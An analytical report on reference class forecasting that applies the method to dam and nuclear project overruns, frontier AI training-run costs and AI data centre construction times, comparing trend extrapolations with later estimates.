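An empirical distribution assigns zero probability to any outcome worse than the worst on record. This matters most where a few overruns are enormous, as with IT projects and dams. In Flyvbjerg and Budzier's data on 269 dams, the median cost overrun was 32 percent and the average was 96 percent. The largest, for the Višegrad dam in Bosnia, was 5,142 percent. Without that dam, the average would have been about 77 percent.

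Such extremes could in principle result from combining incompatible data, because a mixture of steady and volatile groups can have long tails even if neither group does. *Towards a Theory of Modular Natives* (2026) reports that the long tails in a large collection of project data did not depend on the source of the data or on the projects' size, duration, period or type. The collection included only well-documented projects, which may have performed better than the rest, so the true tails could be longer.

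A forecaster can calculate how likely a set of past projects is to include a very bad outcome. If the outcomes are independent and follow the same distribution, the chance that at least one of n projects falls in the worst 5 percent of that distribution is 1 − 0.95ⁿ. This is 37 percent for nine projects, 64 percent for 20 and 90 percent for 45. The calculation is a version of Wilks' formula, which engineers use in nuclear safety.

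Lordan-Perret (2023) applied the formula to the cost of dismantling American nuclear plants, and also drew a smooth curve through the recorded overruns to fill the gaps between them. The standard method gave a contingency of about 57 percent and the smooth curve 48 percent. This nine-point difference from the same data shows how much the choice of curve can affect a forecast when there are few observations. The sample had nine plants, according to Cantarelli, Davis and colleagues (2025) in *Reference class forecasting*, a review of 61 articles. They describe the results as mixed, with reference class forecasting doing better for clients who wanted a high level of certainty and sometimes worse at moderate levels.

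Projects of record size have a further problem, because all their peers are smaller. If cost rises with size, a forecast based on the peers' costs will be too low, and adding more peers will make it worse, since each one is smaller than the last. Forecasting overruns instead of costs helps only if overruns don't depend on size. Giorgio Locatelli's *Why are Megaprojects, Including Nuclear Power Plants, Delivered Overbudget and Late?* describes a study of 245 large dams in which larger dams had larger cost overruns, while region, period and type of dam made no significant difference.

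### How far back to look

A forecaster with too few comparable projects can include older ones. This may do little harm when forecasting overruns, even over long periods. Flyvbjerg and Budzier found that dam overruns had stayed about the same for 60 years. The Swiss study found that reactor overruns hadn't fallen over time either, so it included reactors of every age.

When outcomes do change over time, a longer window reduces the chance error that comes from having a limited number of peers. But it increases the error from age, which is the gap between the peers' true average overrun and the new project's expected overrun. The combined error is the square root of the sum of their squares. In the invented example below, ten comparable projects finish each year, the average overrun rises by 5 percentage points a year, and individual overruns have a standard deviation of 60 points.

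| Window, years | Peers | Error from age | Chance error | Combined error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 5 | 19 | 20 |
| 3 | 30 | 10 | 11 | 15 |
| 5 | 50 | 15 | 8 | 17 |
| 10 | 100 | 28 | 6 | 28 |

Three years is the best window here. If the average rose by 20 points a year, the best window would be the latest year alone, even though that leaves only ten peers. The combined error would be 28 points, compared with 41 for a three-year window. In a field that changes this fast, collecting more old cases doesn't make up for a shortage of recent ones.

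### Remedies and what they assume

Statisticians have several ways to get more from a short or outdated record. Each replaces missing data with an assumption.

When costs are rising quickly, forecasting the ratio of each project's cost to the previous one's allows a forecast to exceed all past costs. Suppose five successive training runs cost $10 million, $20 million, $40 million, $80 million and $160 million. A forecast based on the distribution of these costs would put the sixth between $10 million and $160 million. But each run cost twice as much as the one before, and applying that ratio to the last run gives $320 million. This method works only if whatever drove the growth continues, so it fails if a developer runs short of money or electricity. Five costs also provide only four ratios, and an unusual run affects two of them unless it is the first or last.

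An overrun is also a ratio, and using it to forecast assumes that planners stay as optimistic as before. Locatelli suggests that forecasters could compare construction times instead of budgets if designs are not radically different. This avoids the adjustments for inflation, exchange rates and financing terms that comparing budgets requires.

To remove a trend, the forecaster fits a line to the logarithms of past costs by date, then uses its slope to adjust each cost to the present. The adjusted costs form the forecast distribution. If costs triple each year, a run that cost $20 million two years ago counts as a $180 million run today. Because the line is fitted to the whole record, one unusual run affects the forecast less than it does with ratios, but the forecast responds slowly if the growth rate changes.

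The method assumes that the trend continues and that the forecaster has estimated it well. If costs in fact double each year, the old run should count as $80 million, and if they quadruple, as $320 million. With a short record, the forecaster may not be able to tell which rate is right, and the error grows with every year of the forecast. A range based only on the scatter around the line leaves out this uncertainty, so it is too narrow.

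The forecaster can give each case a weight that halves with every year of age, instead of excluding all cases past a fixed age. This assumes that relevance fades gradually, but a new kind of chip might make all earlier cases obsolete at once. Weighting also reduces the effective number of peers, which is the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of the squared weights. For 45 runs spread evenly over five years, that number is about 25. When costs are rising, the forecast will still lag behind the trend because it is an average of past costs.

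Forecasters can also give more weight to the most similar cases. Cantarelli and colleagues describe an experiment by Lovallo, Clarke and Camerer (2012) in which weighting cases by similarity produced better forecasts than regression. But people set the weights by judgement, so an optimistic planner could give more weight to the projects that went well.

**Partial pooling.** A forecaster who can't decide whether two kinds of project belong together can take a weighted average of the narrow class and the broad one:

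estimate = w × average of the narrow class + (1 − w) × average of all classes

w = n ÷ (n + k)

Here n is the number of cases in the narrow class, and k is the variance within classes divided by the variance between their averages. If classes differ little from one another, k is large and the estimate stays close to the broad average. For the 11 high-level waste stores, with a k of 20 chosen for illustration, w is 0.35. The median is 40 percent for the stores and 67 percent for all nuclear projects, and if we treat these medians as averages, the estimate is about 57 percent. This assumes that the classes are related and that there is no particular reason to think the new one is an exception. Estimating k properly requires data on many classes, so a forecaster with only two or three is mostly guessing at its value.

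Kahneman and Tversky's correction formula uses a single correlation to blend an expert's estimate with the forecast from past projects. Another approach weights each forecast by the inverse of its variance, so that the more certain forecast counts for more. For example, if the forecast from past projects is a 60 percent overrun with a standard deviation of 40 points, and the expert's is 20 percent with a standard deviation of 20 points, the expert's forecast gets four times the weight and the blended forecast is 28 percent.

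In *Reference Class Forecasting*, Bordley (2014) used Bayes' theorem to combine a reference class with a statistical model of healthcare costs in this general way. The blend had a smaller variance and a smaller error than either forecast alone. Only the smaller error is evidence that blending works, because adding an independent source always reduces the variance in the simple formula above. Cantarelli and colleagues note that the test used simulated decisions instead of real projects.

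Blending assumes that experts state their uncertainty accurately. An engineer who overconfidently halves her margin of error quadruples the weight of her estimate. Flyvbjerg and colleagues warned in their Hong Kong study that adjusting a reference class forecast can bring back the bias it was meant to remove, and advised doing so only with strong evidence that the project differs from past ones. But forecasts have to rely more on such judgement when there are fewer peers.

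### Can a new technology have a reference class?

Experts disagree about whether to use the method when a project has few real precedents. Flyvbjerg and Budzier say that 20 to 30 similar projects are usually enough to start. If those projects are exchangeable with the new one, the new project has a 3 to 5 percent chance of exceeding all of them. A sample of that size is large enough to set a budget with an 80 percent chance of being sufficient, but too small to estimate the risk of a rare disaster.

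Locatelli thinks reference class forecasting cannot be applied to nuclear plants with radically different designs, and doubts that it works where there are very few comparable projects, as in dismantling old plants. He recommends benchmarking, which examines how particular project characteristics affect performance. *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013), which supports the use of reference classes, concedes that new technology makes it harder to choose one.

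Reference class forecasting can help with an unusual project if others have already built similar ones. Advocates sometimes claim that unusual projects benefit most. The American Planning Association, in an endorsement quoted in *Policy and Planning for Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013), called the method beneficial for non-routine projects such as stadiums and museums. A town planning its first stadium can look up hundreds of others, but nobody has yet built an equivalent of a reactor with a new design or a training run ten times larger than any before.

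In *The Uniqueness Trap*, Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues argue that hardly any project is new in that stronger sense. They asked the managers of 219 IT projects to rate how unique their project was, from one to ten. Each extra point was associated with a cost overrun about five percentage points higher. They then compared the 59 projects rated seven or higher with a database of 6,219 others, and found that in every case the same organisation or industry had already done something similar. One manager gave a ten to the installation of a standard warehouse program because nobody had used it in the Czech Republic before, although his company had already installed it in nearly 1,000 other places.

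This is good evidence that managers exaggerate how unusual their projects are. It is weaker evidence about frontier technology, because the 59 projects were ordinary business systems. The researchers also didn't test whether the similar projects would have predicted the new ones' costs, which a forecaster needs to know.

Their better argument is that a rough class is more useful than none. In 2004 a Swedish official had to estimate the cost of dismantling the country's nuclear plants, but Flyvbjerg said he had no data on such work. The official proposed using overruns from roads, bridges, tunnels and railways as a minimum, because he assumed nuclear work would be riskier. The government could start collecting money from the industry on that basis and raise the payments as it learned more.

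Setting a floor on a project's cost or schedule requires much less similarity to past projects than a full forecast does. The new project only has to be at least as risky as the old ones. A floor can show that a plan is too optimistic, but not how much to add. The same source suggests splitting an unfamiliar project into parts that have precedents. This works for the individual parts but leaves out problems in fitting them together, which may be where a new technology causes the most trouble.

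Nobody has built a fusion power station, so planners have to use a rough reference class. *Extension of the fusion power plant costing standard* (2026) describes how programmes such as Britain's STEP group nuclear fission plants, large scientific facilities, space missions and transport projects into one class. According to the paper, patterns of risk may not carry over between such different fields, but this is the only practical way to correct early estimates with data.

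Two findings in Cantarelli and colleagues' review suggest that a rough reference class can do harm. Batselier and Vanhoucke compared forecasting methods using four classes, ranging from construction projects in general to the finishing of offices. Reference class forecasting beat the alternatives only when the past projects were sufficiently similar to the new one. Jenkins and colleagues (2022) examined 57 hydropower projects financed by the World Bank and found that using reference class forecasting to decide which to build would have prevented some bad investments but also ruled out some good ones, without improving the economic results overall. Too large an uplift can therefore lose money by ruling out good projects.

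Flyvbjerg and Budzier also say that a reference class allows for problems nobody has identified, because past outcomes include the effects of whatever went wrong. Critics in the review reply that nobody can calculate the probability of something truly unforeseen. Flyvbjerg and Budzier's argument is reasonable for a technology that has been stable for decades, since the total effect of surprises may stay roughly the same even if each one is different. There is little reason to expect this of a new technology. A rough reference class can still show that a plan with almost no contingency is implausible, but it gives little support to an exact uplift.

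### When rivals choose their own classes

A forecaster has more freedom to choose a convenient reference class when there is less data to settle which one is best. For the Swiss repository, that choice can affect how much plant operators pay, because they contribute to state-controlled funds according to the expected cost. The public bears the risk if the funds fall short. The foundation that commissioned the study, the Schweizerische Energie-Stiftung, had already called for a larger safety surcharge.

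The study's totals imply an estimate of about CHF 8.3 billion before any uplift. The table applies the median overrun from each of the study's groups to that figure.

| Reference class | Projects | Median overrun | Budget for a 50% risk, CHF billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep underground mines | 20 | 0% | 8.3 |
| Shallower underground mines | 11 | 33% | 11.0 |
| High-level waste stores | 11 | 40% | 11.6 |
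| All nuclear projects | 216 | 67% | 13.9 |
| Stores for less radioactive waste | 11 | 73% | 14.4 |

The study used all nuclear projects and concluded that the government's latest estimate of CHF 12 billion was too low. If it had used only the high-level waste stores, the same method would have roughly confirmed that estimate. An operator who wanted to pay less could have pointed out that a deep repository is essentially a deep mine, and that half of the deep mines had no overrun. There are arguments for each of these choices, and none would have required false figures.

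An AI company could likewise compare its next data centre with its own recent sites, while its critics compare it with nuclear power stations. Project sponsors can also manipulate the estimate itself. Cantarelli and colleagues cite warnings that a sponsor who expects an uplift to be added to the budget later may submit a lower figure.

Lawyers face the same difficulty when they use statistics about groups to value a house or estimate how much a drug smuggler carried. *A Practical Solution to the Reference Class Problem*, an essay in the *Columbia Law Review*, notes that such evidence is easy to manipulate when lawyers can choose the categories freely, and proposes choosing between classes by statistical model selection. These methods generally favour classifications that fit past data and penalise complex ones, so an advocate can't gain by inventing ever narrower groups. Both sides can still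 propose classes but have to accept the same scoring rule.

The rule works best with plenty of data. Roth and Tolbert argue in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem At Scale* (2025) that statistical methods can greatly reduce the problem for someone making many predictions, but can't solve it for a single case. A bank with thousands of loans can compare rival classes by how well they predicted defaults, while a forecaster of frontier training runs has far fewer results to test them against.

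*A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* gives an upper limit on the chance that a biased forecasting method looks accurate in a random sample of its forecasts. The limit rises quickly as the sample shrinks. If a method overestimates probabilities by 20 percentage points on average, the chance that its average error looks smaller than 5 points is at most about 10 percent in a sample of 200 forecasts, but the limit is 80 percent in a sample of 20. The true chance may be much lower, but the formula gives little assurance that a sample of 20 would reveal the bias.

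Rival forecasters can make manipulation harder by agreeing on the class, the covariates and the level of risk before anyone calculates an uplift. If they can't agree, they can publish the forecast from each defensible class. For the Swiss repository, the medians alone would have ranged from CHF 8 billion to CHF 14 billion, which would have shown readers that the choice of class mattered more than any later calculation.

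## How well do past training runs predict the budget of the next one?

AI companies rarely publish what a training run cost, so almost all public figures are estimates. The most thorough come from researchers at Epoch AI and Stanford University. *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) covers up to 45 models, each of which ranked among the top ten in training computation when it was released. By their estimates, the cost of the final training run had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016, with a 95 percent interval of 2.0 to 3.1.

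### What counts as the cost of a model

A developer that owns its chips still has them after a training run, but they are worth less, because newer chips do the same work more cheaply. The researchers' preferred measure, which they explain in *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024), counts this loss of value and adds the cost of electricity. For each chip,

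loss of value = value at the start of the run × 0.32 × hours of use ÷ 8,760

where 8,760 is the number of hours in a year and 0.32 is the yearly rate at which chips lose value. The researchers based that rate on how quickly chips had improved in performance per dollar.

Suppose a developer pays $30,000 for each chip, including its share of the servers and networking, and starts a three-month run a year after the chip went on sale. By then the chip is worth about 72 percent of its price, or $21,700, and it loses about $1,750 of that during the run. With 10,000 chips, the run costs $17.5 million plus electricity, although the developer paid $300 million for the hardware.

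The researchers also estimated costs by multiplying chip-hours by public rental prices. These estimates were about twice as high on average as those based on owning the chips, but grew at almost the same rate. The researchers think rental prices overstate what large developers pay, because these companies mostly own their chips or negotiate private deals.

Both measures leave out experiments, failed attempts and research staff. The researchers estimated these for only four models: OpenAI's GPT-3 and GPT-4, Google's Gemini Ultra and Meta's OPT-175B. To estimate staff costs, they counted the people credited on each model's research paper. For most of the models, they assumed a typical contributor had spent a fifth of their working time on the model, with median pay of $330,000 a year. Staff made up 29 to 49 percent of the development cost.

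The definition changes the cost of GPT-4 by a factor of 20:

| What counts as the cost of GPT-4 | $ million |
|---|---|
| Final run: chips' loss of value and electricity | 40 |
| Final run: renting the chips | about 80 |
| Final run and experiments: hardware's loss of value | 90 |
| The same, plus electricity and staff | about 140 to 190 |
| Buying the hardware | 800 |

The second figure assumes that GPT-4 had the average ratio of rental cost to loss of value. The fourth uses hardware's share of development cost in the four models, which was 47 to 64 percent.

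The development figures may well be too low. Cottier and colleagues assumed that developing a model takes 1.2 to 4 times as much computation as its final run. But Denain and Wu's later figures for three companies imply that total spending on research computing was 4.4 to 10 times the spending on final runs. The two ranges aren't strictly comparable, because a company's research spending also covers future models and ones it never releases.

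Those shares are uncertain too. Denain and Wu could only estimate that training Hailuo 02, a MiniMax video model, cost between $5 million and $51 million. Their median estimate of $18 million was about 40 percent of the company's total for final runs. Leaving out MiniMax's video models lowers final runs' share of its research computing from 22.6 to 12.2 percent.

### What company accounts add

Company accounts record actual spending, but for the whole company, not for each model. Zitron (2026), in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*, published figures from OpenAI's audited accounts, which the *Financial Times* verified. OpenAI spent $7.8 billion on research and development in 2024 and $19.2 billion in 2025. Microsoft received $10.6 billion of the 2025 figure, which Zitron thinks most likely paid for training models.

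Final training runs account for only a small part of an AI developer's research budget. Of OpenAI's $7.8 billion research budget in 2024, Epoch AI estimates that about $5 billion went to research computing, including only about $0.5 billion (6 percent of the budget) for the final runs of models released between April 2024 and March 2025. The $5 billion figure is doubtful. In another analysis, Epoch AI used a reported $3 billion for training models and $1 billion for "research compute amortization", and said it wasn't clear what the division meant.

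Anthropic spent $8.945 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, according to EconoTimes' report on its share sale filing, *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). Less than a third of this went on serving customers, Downing reports in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). In the third quarter alone, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* reports that computing expenditure is growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI.

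Both companies' computing budgets have therefore grown faster than the estimated cost of final runs. Some of the extra money pays for serving customers, and some presumably pays for experiments. A forecaster who applied the growth rate of Anthropic's computing budget to the cost of its last training run would assume that final runs keep a constant share of that budget, and nobody outside the company knows whether they do. Other costs aren't always reported separately either. When Epoch AI broke down spending at Anthropic, MiniMax and Z.ai, it couldn't isolate staff costs at Anthropic.

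### How fast do costs grow?

The growth rate depends heavily on which models the analyst includes. Epoch AI's earlier *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* (2023) found that training cost grew about 3.1-fold a year across 124 notable systems, but only 1.6-fold across the 25 "large-scale" systems, which used unusually large amounts of computation for their time.

| Models included | Growth per year | Growth over three years |
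|---|---|---|
| 25 large-scale systems, 2015–2022 | 1.6-fold | 4-fold |
| Ten largest at each date, to 2023 | 2.4-fold | 14-fold |
| The same, 95 percent interval | 2.0- to 3.1-fold | 8- to 30-fold |
| The same, without Google's chips | about 3-fold | 27-fold |
| 124 notable systems, 2009–2022 | 3.1-fold | 30-fold |

The low growth rate for large-scale systems is largely due to DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero, a program that taught itself the board game Go. It cost an estimated $1.5 million in 2017, and no other system exceeded that for about four years. Growth looks slow when the record starts with an unusually expensive system. Epoch AI pointed out at the time that the cost of large-scale systems couldn't keep growing more slowly than the average for long, because ordinary systems would soon have cost more than the largest ones.

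Google rents out its chips but doesn't sell them, so they have no purchase price. For one generation, the TPU v4, Cottier and colleagues estimated that a chip cost about $2,200 to make and that a comparable chip from another company would have sold for about $12,100. They used a figure in between, $5,200. In their main sample, 19 of the 41 models depended on estimates like this, and leaving those models out raised the growth rate to about threefold.

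A forecaster who starts from GPT-4's $40 million would predict a cost of about $550 million three years later, with a range from $320 million to $1.2 billion. This range covers only the uncertainty about the trend. Release date accounts for 58 percent of the variation in the logarithm of individual models' costs. If the models were spread evenly over the period, a typical model's cost was roughly a factor of five or six above or below the trend line. A forecast for a particular company's next model, rather than the world's most expensive, needs a range at least that wide.

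The trend may change. According to Epoch AI, longer training runs have contributed about a third of the growth in training computation since 2018, and this contribution may end around 2027. Developers could compensate by using more chips, and costs would then continue to rise. This uncertainty also affects other forecasts. For example, Epoch AI's projection of how many large models companies will release by 2030 has a conservative and an aggressive scenario, which differ partly in the assumed investment in the largest run.

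### A forecast for PaLM

Epoch AI's 2023 study gives costs for five well-known models, using a single method that counts only the price of the chips, spread over two years of use. These figures are therefore not comparable with the later estimates for GPT-4.

| Model | Developer | Published | Estimated cost, $ million |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero | DeepMind | October 2017 | 1.5 |
| GPT-3 | OpenAI | May 2020 | 0.7 |
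| Megatron-Turing NLG | Microsoft and Nvidia | October 2021 | 2.1 |
| PaLM | Google | April 2022 | 3.2 |
| Minerva | Google | June 2022 | 3.3 |

Suppose a forecaster wants to predict the cost of PaLM, a language model, from the three earlier models. She ranks all four by publication date and by number of weights, and both covariates give the same order: AlphaGo Zero, GPT-3, Megatron-Turing, PaLM. The rank deviations from PaLM add up to 2 for Megatron-Turing, 4 for GPT-3 and 6 for AlphaGo Zero. If she keeps the two closest peers, she uses Megatron-Turing and GPT-3.

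Adding the second covariate did not change which peers were chosen. Developers have tended to build larger models over time, so ranking the largest models by date or by size gives much the same order. All of PaLM's possible peers are also both older and smaller than it.

The forecaster can use the two peers' costs as they are or adjust them for cost growth between their publication and PaLM's. The table shows the results with the growth rates for large-scale systems and for all systems, along with two trend lines that don't use peers.

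| Method | Forecast for PaLM, $ million |
|---|---|
| Costs of the two peers, unadjusted | 0.7 and 2.1 |
| Adjusted for growth of 1.6-fold a year | 1.6 and 2.6 |
| Adjusted for growth of 3.2-fold a year | about 6 and 3.7 |
| Trend line through the three earlier models | 1.4 |
| Trend line through all 124 systems | about 0.06 |
| Epoch AI's estimate of the actual cost | 3.2 |

PaLM cost more than either peer, as expected when costs are rising. Adjusting for growth brought the forecasts closer to PaLM's actual cost, but both were too low at the slower growth rate and too high at the faster one. The choice of growth rate mattered as much as the choice of peers. The forecast from Megatron-Turing alone was within about 20 percent of the actual cost at either rate, because Megatron-Turing was only six months old and needed little adjustment.

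The trend lines were less accurate. The line through the three earlier models is almost flat because AlphaGo Zero was so expensive. The line through all 124 systems describes an average research project, and PaLM cost about 50 times as much as that line predicts.

This is one forecast with two peers, so it illustrates the calculation but doesn't show which method is better. It also makes the adjusted forecasts look slightly better than they should, because the growth rates come from data that include PaLM and a few later models. A forecaster in early 2022 would have had to estimate the growth rates without those models.

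Minerva's cost looks much easier to predict because Google made the model by training PaLM further on mathematical and scientific text. PaLM, its closest peer, cost $3.2 million, and Minerva's estimated cost is $3.3 million, so the two figures mostly describe the same run. Cottier and colleagues left such derived models out of their sample to avoid counting costs twice. Any backtest on training runs has to do the same, or it will credit the forecaster for matching a model with the one it was built from.

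For a longer gap, a forecaster could predict GPT-4's cost from GPT-3's. Cottier and colleagues estimated that the hardware for developing GPT-3, including experiments, cost $4 million. Growth of 2.4-fold a year for almost three years would bring that to about $46 million for GPT-4. This is roughly half their estimate of $90 million, because OpenAI's spending grew about threefold a year between the two models.

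### Why computation appears to predict cost

Training computation would be an extremely good covariate for predicting training budgets in a backtest, but mostly because researchers use it to calculate the costs. The 2023 study divided the number of operations in each run by the number that a dollar bought at that date, based on a trend line that doubles about every two and a half years. Its cost estimates therefore depend only on computation and date, and a forecaster who selected peers on those two covariates would be rediscovering the formula. The number of weights has the same problem to a lesser degree, because larger models generally take more computation to train.

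Epoch AI noted that the growth rate of cost follows from two other trends. Earlier work had found that computation grew fivefold (10^0.7) each year, while performance per dollar improved by a factor of about 1.3 (10^0.12). Dividing the first factor by the second gives 3.8-fold growth in cost, reasonably close to the 3.2-fold growth that the study found with this method.

Estimates based on chip-hours are less circular when they start from the number of chips and the length of the run, but outsiders often don't have those figures. A proper test would need costs from invoices or accounts, but the published accounts don't give the cost of each run separately.

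A covariate also has to be known before the outcome. A developer decides how much computation to use at about the same time as it sets the budget, and for much the same reasons. Someone who knew the planned computation for a future model would already know most of what there is to know about its cost. An outsider has to forecast the computation before using it to predict the cost.

### How earlier forecasts turned out

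Forecasts of training costs now have a short track record. Epoch AI's 2023 study included several forecasts of the cost of the world's most expensive training run. Extending the overall trend from Minerva gave about $60 million for the beginning of 2025. The study's best guess was $380 million, with a 90 percent interval of $55 million to $1.5 billion, after adjusting for likely bias in the cost estimates and for a slowdown in growth. The study notes that these adjustments relied partly on intuition.

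The best guess was much closer. Epoch AI later estimated that the final training runs of all the models OpenAI released in the year to March 2025, including GPT-4.5, would have cost about $500 million at rental prices. If GPT-4.5 accounted for most of that, the guess was about right and the trend was too low by a factor of about six. The study also extended the trend for large-scale systems, which gave $80 million by 2030, with an interval of $6 million to $700 million, but costs passed $80 million years before then.

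In 2024, Cottier and colleagues forecast that the most expensive publicly announced model would cost about $1 billion by the start of 2027. They started with GPT-4's cost of $40 million in March 2023 and applied growth of 2.4-fold a year. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* tracks the record cost in Epoch AI's database, defined the same way. As of July 2026, the most expensive run had cost roughly ten times as much as GPT-4, which would be about $400 million.

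By that date, the trend implied a cost of about $740 million, and the 95 percent interval for the growth rate implied a range of $400 million to $1.7 billion. The outcome was at the bottom of that range. Costs had roughly doubled each year, and the record cost would have to rise another 2.5-fold in six months for the forecast to be correct.

However, the database covers only some models, and Poleg notes that the record may change as Epoch AI adds estimates. Company accounts suggest that the true figure could be higher. If two-thirds of Anthropic's spending on computing in the first half of 2026 went to research, and between 10 and 23 percent of that research spending went to final runs, those runs cost between $600 million and $1.4 billion in six months. OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion on computing in 2026. If 62 percent of that is for research, as with its payments to Microsoft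 in 2025, and a tenth of the research spending is for final runs, those runs will cost about $3 billion over the year. One of these companies may well have paid $1 billion for a single run already, but the spending shares used in these estimates come from 2024 and 2025 and may have changed.

The definition of cost also affects whether the forecast looks right. A run that costs $400 million when measured by the chips' loss of value costs about $800 million at rental prices, which are typically about twice as high. If cost means the price of buying the hardware, GPT-4 had already cost nearly $1 billion before the forecast was made.

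Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, expected costs to rise faster. In an April 2024 interview cited by Cottier and colleagues, he said developers would probably spend close to $1 billion on a single run that year and up to $10 billion within the next two years. By Epoch AI's definition, no known run had reached $1 billion by July 2026. A $10 billion run by then is very unlikely under any definition that excludes hardware purchases, since it would have cost more than all of Anthropic's computing in the first half of 2026 and about three times the estimate for OpenAI's final runs in the whole year.

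Amodei may have meant the whole cost of developing a model, which would make his figures more reasonable. OpenAI alone spent several billion dollars on research computing in 2024. But on the narrower definition, his figures were less accurate than those of researchers who extended a trend from public data, even though he had access to real budgets. The head of a company that is raising money also has reasons to predict that very large sums will be needed.

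| Forecast | Expected cost | Best available evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's overall trend, 2023 | $60 million at the start of 2025 | Several times too low |
| Epoch AI's best guess, 2023 | $380 million in 2025 | About right |
| Large-scale trend, 2023 | $80 million by 2030 | Passed years early |
| 2.4-fold trend, 2024 | $1 billion by the start of 2027 | About $400 million in July 2026 |
| Amodei, 2024 | Close to $1 billion in 2024 | Probably too early |
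| Amodei, 2024 | Up to $10 billion within two years | Probably far too high |

Epoch AI's judgement improved on its trend, but Amodei's did not improve on the later trend, so these few related forecasts don't show whether judgement is generally better or worse than extending a trend.

### The Manhattan Project and Apollo as comparisons

Training costs cannot keep growing once developers run out of money. In its 2023 study, Epoch AI took 1 percent of American GDP, or $233 billion, as a possible limit on the cost of a single run. Costs would reach this limit in 2032 on the overall trend and in 2047 on the large-scale trend. Epoch AI's best guess was 2040, with an interval of 2033 to 2062.

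The Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme are a very weak reference class for training budgets, though people often compare AI with them when asking how much a country would pay for it. The American government paid for both projects and neither had to earn revenue, whereas AI companies pay for training from sales and investment. Both projects also lasted several years and included factories, staff and a great deal of research, so their closest equivalent is a company's entire AI budget, or even a whole country's, rather than one training run.

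Both projects are also famous because they succeeded, so they provide no evidence about expensive programmes that governments cancelled. Even if a future AI programme were exchangeable with them, it would have a one in three chance of costing more than both. The two projects don't provide a distribution of costs, but they do show that a government can pay for a very large technical project when it considers the goal urgent enough, which is a reason not to treat today's private budgets as a ceiling.

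### Why nobody can measure overruns

Forecasting overruns would avoid some of these problems, but AI companies keep the budgets for their training runs secret. Even if they published the budgets, the overruns would be hard to interpret.

Unlike a company building a bridge, which has to finish it, a company training a model can stop early, use fewer chips, train a smaller model or leave out some of the data. Suppose a company approves $500 million for a run. A fault ruins the first attempt after $100 million, and the team trains a smaller model with the remaining $400 million. The company has spent exactly what it planned but got a smaller model than it planned. An outsider who estimates the cost of the final run from its computation gets $400 million, which looks like a saving of 20 percent.

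Edinburgh's council similarly ended its tram line early when money ran out. The missing section was visible on a map, so the inquiry could allow for it. With a training run, only the developer knows what it originally planned to build, so a useful record of overruns would have to include the planned computation and expected performance as well as the money.

A reference class of released models also leaves out the worst cases, which would matter most to someone setting a contingency budget. If a run fails completely, the company may never announce it, and the cost appears only in its total for research.

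Developers are in a better position than outsiders to make this forecast because they know what they planned to spend on past runs. A company that has kept records of its approved budgets, restarts and actual spending could calculate an uplift for its next run, as transport planners do for their projects. It would have few large runs to use, though, and those would be far from independent.

Outsiders may be able to measure overruns for whole companies before they can do so for individual training runs. For example, they could compare OpenAI's accounts for 2026 with its plan to spend $50 billion on computing. The comparison will still be ambiguous, because if OpenAI spends $60 billion, its projects may have cost more than it expected, or it may have done more because its revenue was higher.

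## How well do past building projects predict when an AI data centre will open?

Data centres are easier to forecast than training budgets. Developers announce opening dates and file building permits, and satellites photograph the sites, so an outsider can often compare a plan with its outcome. There are also more past cases, since Epoch AI covered 99 AI data centres in late 2026. A forecaster who wanted 20 peers would keep about a fifth of those, compared with almost half of the 45 training runs.

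### How satellite images become dates

Epoch AI looks for three milestones at each site: land clearing starts, the first building opens, and the whole site can draw 1 gigawatt (GW). A gigawatt is 1,000 megawatts, roughly what a million American homes use.

Land clearing is visible even in low-resolution satellite images, which are available about every three days if the sky is clear. The opening is harder to date because a finished building looks much the same with or without working computers inside. Epoch AI therefore assumes that a building opens 150 days after its roof is finished, or later if cooling or power equipment is still missing. Permits, company announcements and drone footage sometimes give a better date. At Meta's Prometheus site in Ohio, an infrared video showed which buildings were giving off heat.

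To estimate power, the analysts usually measure the cooling equipment, which has to match the heat from the computers. If they know how many chips a site has, they multiply that number by the power each chip's server draws, which is more reliable. Both calculations give the power for the computing hardware alone, called IT power. The total is then

total power = IT power × overhead factor

Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* gives default factors of about 1.2 for companies such as Google and Amazon and 1.4 for others. About 80 percent of its IT power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. A site estimated at 1,000 MW could easily have 750 or 1,300 MW, so the estimated date it passed a gigawatt may be off by months.

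Some of the recorded opening dates were estimated from similar cases. Epoch AI dated five buildings at Amazon's site in New Carlisle, Indiana, by how long earlier buildings there had taken. A test of a forecasting method on this record should use only openings confirmed by a company or a thermal image, because otherwise it would partly compare forecasts with other estimates instead of actual openings.

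### Build times at six large sites

The table gives build times for six of the largest American sites, calculated from Epoch AI's pages on *Colossus 2*, *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle*, *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*, *Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta*, *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin* and *Meta Prometheus*. The last column uses an overhead factor of 1.2 for the Amazon site and 1.4 for the other two sites that passed a gigawatt.

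| Site | Owner of the chips | Land clearing began | Months to first opening | Months to 1 GW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | xAI, now SpaceXAI | February 2025 | 8 | 16 |
| New Carlisle | Amazon | February 2024 | 16 | 25 |
| Abilene | Oracle | May 2024 | 16 | 29 |
| Fairwater Atlanta | Microsoft | April 2023 | 30 | Not reached |
| Fairwater Wisconsin | Microsoft | July 2023 | 33 | Not reached |
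| Prometheus | Meta | April 2022 | 41 | Not reached |

If a new site were exchangeable with these six, it would have a 71 percent chance of opening its first building between 8 and 41 months after land clearing. That range is too wide to plan around, and the sites are not very alike. At Colossus 2, for example, xAI cleared land next to an existing building.

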